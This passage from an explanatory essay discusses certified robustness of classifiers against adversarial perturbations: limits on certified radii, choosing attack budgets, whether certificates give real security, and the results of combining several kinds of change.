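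For Hamming distance, the conflict sets an exact limit on certified radii. Suppose two inputs have different correct labels and differ in D positions. If a classifier gets both right, their certified radii can add up to at most D − 1. If the sum were larger, the two l0 balls would share an input, and the classifier would have to give it two different labels. In the example, the 4 and the 9 could have radii of 4 and 5, but not 5 each.

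The constant-in-the-ball risk has the same problem, because a classifier can score well on it by ignoring real differences.

One option is to set the budget, the number of changes an attacker may make, according to the application. Adding unused features to malware leaves it just as malicious, so even an unlimited budget for additions can be sensible. For images of digits, the budget should stay below the number of pixel changes that could turn one digit into another. In a film review, replacing even one adjective may be too much.

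This reply weakens the objection considerably, but a single budget per application may still be too crude. A thick, clearly drawn 0 can lose many pixels and remain a 0, while a badly written 4 may be only a few pixels from a 9. Setting a separate budget for each input would solve this, but it would require knowing where the true label changes. Nobody has a simple rule for that, which is why a classifier is needed in the first place.

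### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make deployed systems secure, even when the certificate uses a sensible norm. A certificate doesn't show that the current prediction is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. For the six-bit classifier in the first section, flipping the first five bits produces a wrong answer with a certified radius of 1, the same radius as for the original input.

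They recommend showing the certified radius only to trusted users, because an attacker who sees it learns where not to search. They also caution that a radius of 2 means little by itself, since it might include every other example in one dataset and none in another. They worry most that people will hear the word "guarantee", overestimate their protection and neglect other security measures.

A certificate on a tampered input can still be useful. If an attacker changed at most k positions, the clean input lies within distance k of the one the system received. A certified radius of k on the received input then proves that the system would have given the clean input the same answer, even if the tampering goes undetected. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker's limit is known, so the disagreement is mostly about how often anyone knows that limit.

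A limit on the number of changed inputs is plausible when, for example, an engineer has good reason to expect at most three faulty sensors out of 100. It is harder to justify for a sticker, since a 5 × 5 patch covers 25 pixels, more than the median radius of any CIFAR-10 certificate described above. For malware, a limit on changed features may not match what an attacker can do to a working app.

The best argument for simple threat models is that other researchers can test robustness claims made under them. Shirian and colleagues note that norm limits make comparisons between attacks and models reproducible. The robustness claim for thermometer encoding specified a dataset, a norm and a budget, so a later attack could refute it. A claim of robustness to "realistic attacks" would have been much harder to disprove. Exact verification also requires a precisely defined set of inputs.

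These tests are more useful when a network fails them than when it passes. If replacing 12 pixels fools a network, a stronger attacker who can make the same changes will fool it too, whereas a pass covers only the changes tested. This supports Cullen and colleagues' warning about how people present certificates, but it is not a reason to stop using simple threat models.

Cullen and colleagues suggest covering more kinds of change, possibly by combining several certificates. This could still leave gaps if an attacker mixes different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against both l-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts. It classified 83.8 percent of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, but only 62.6 percent when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.
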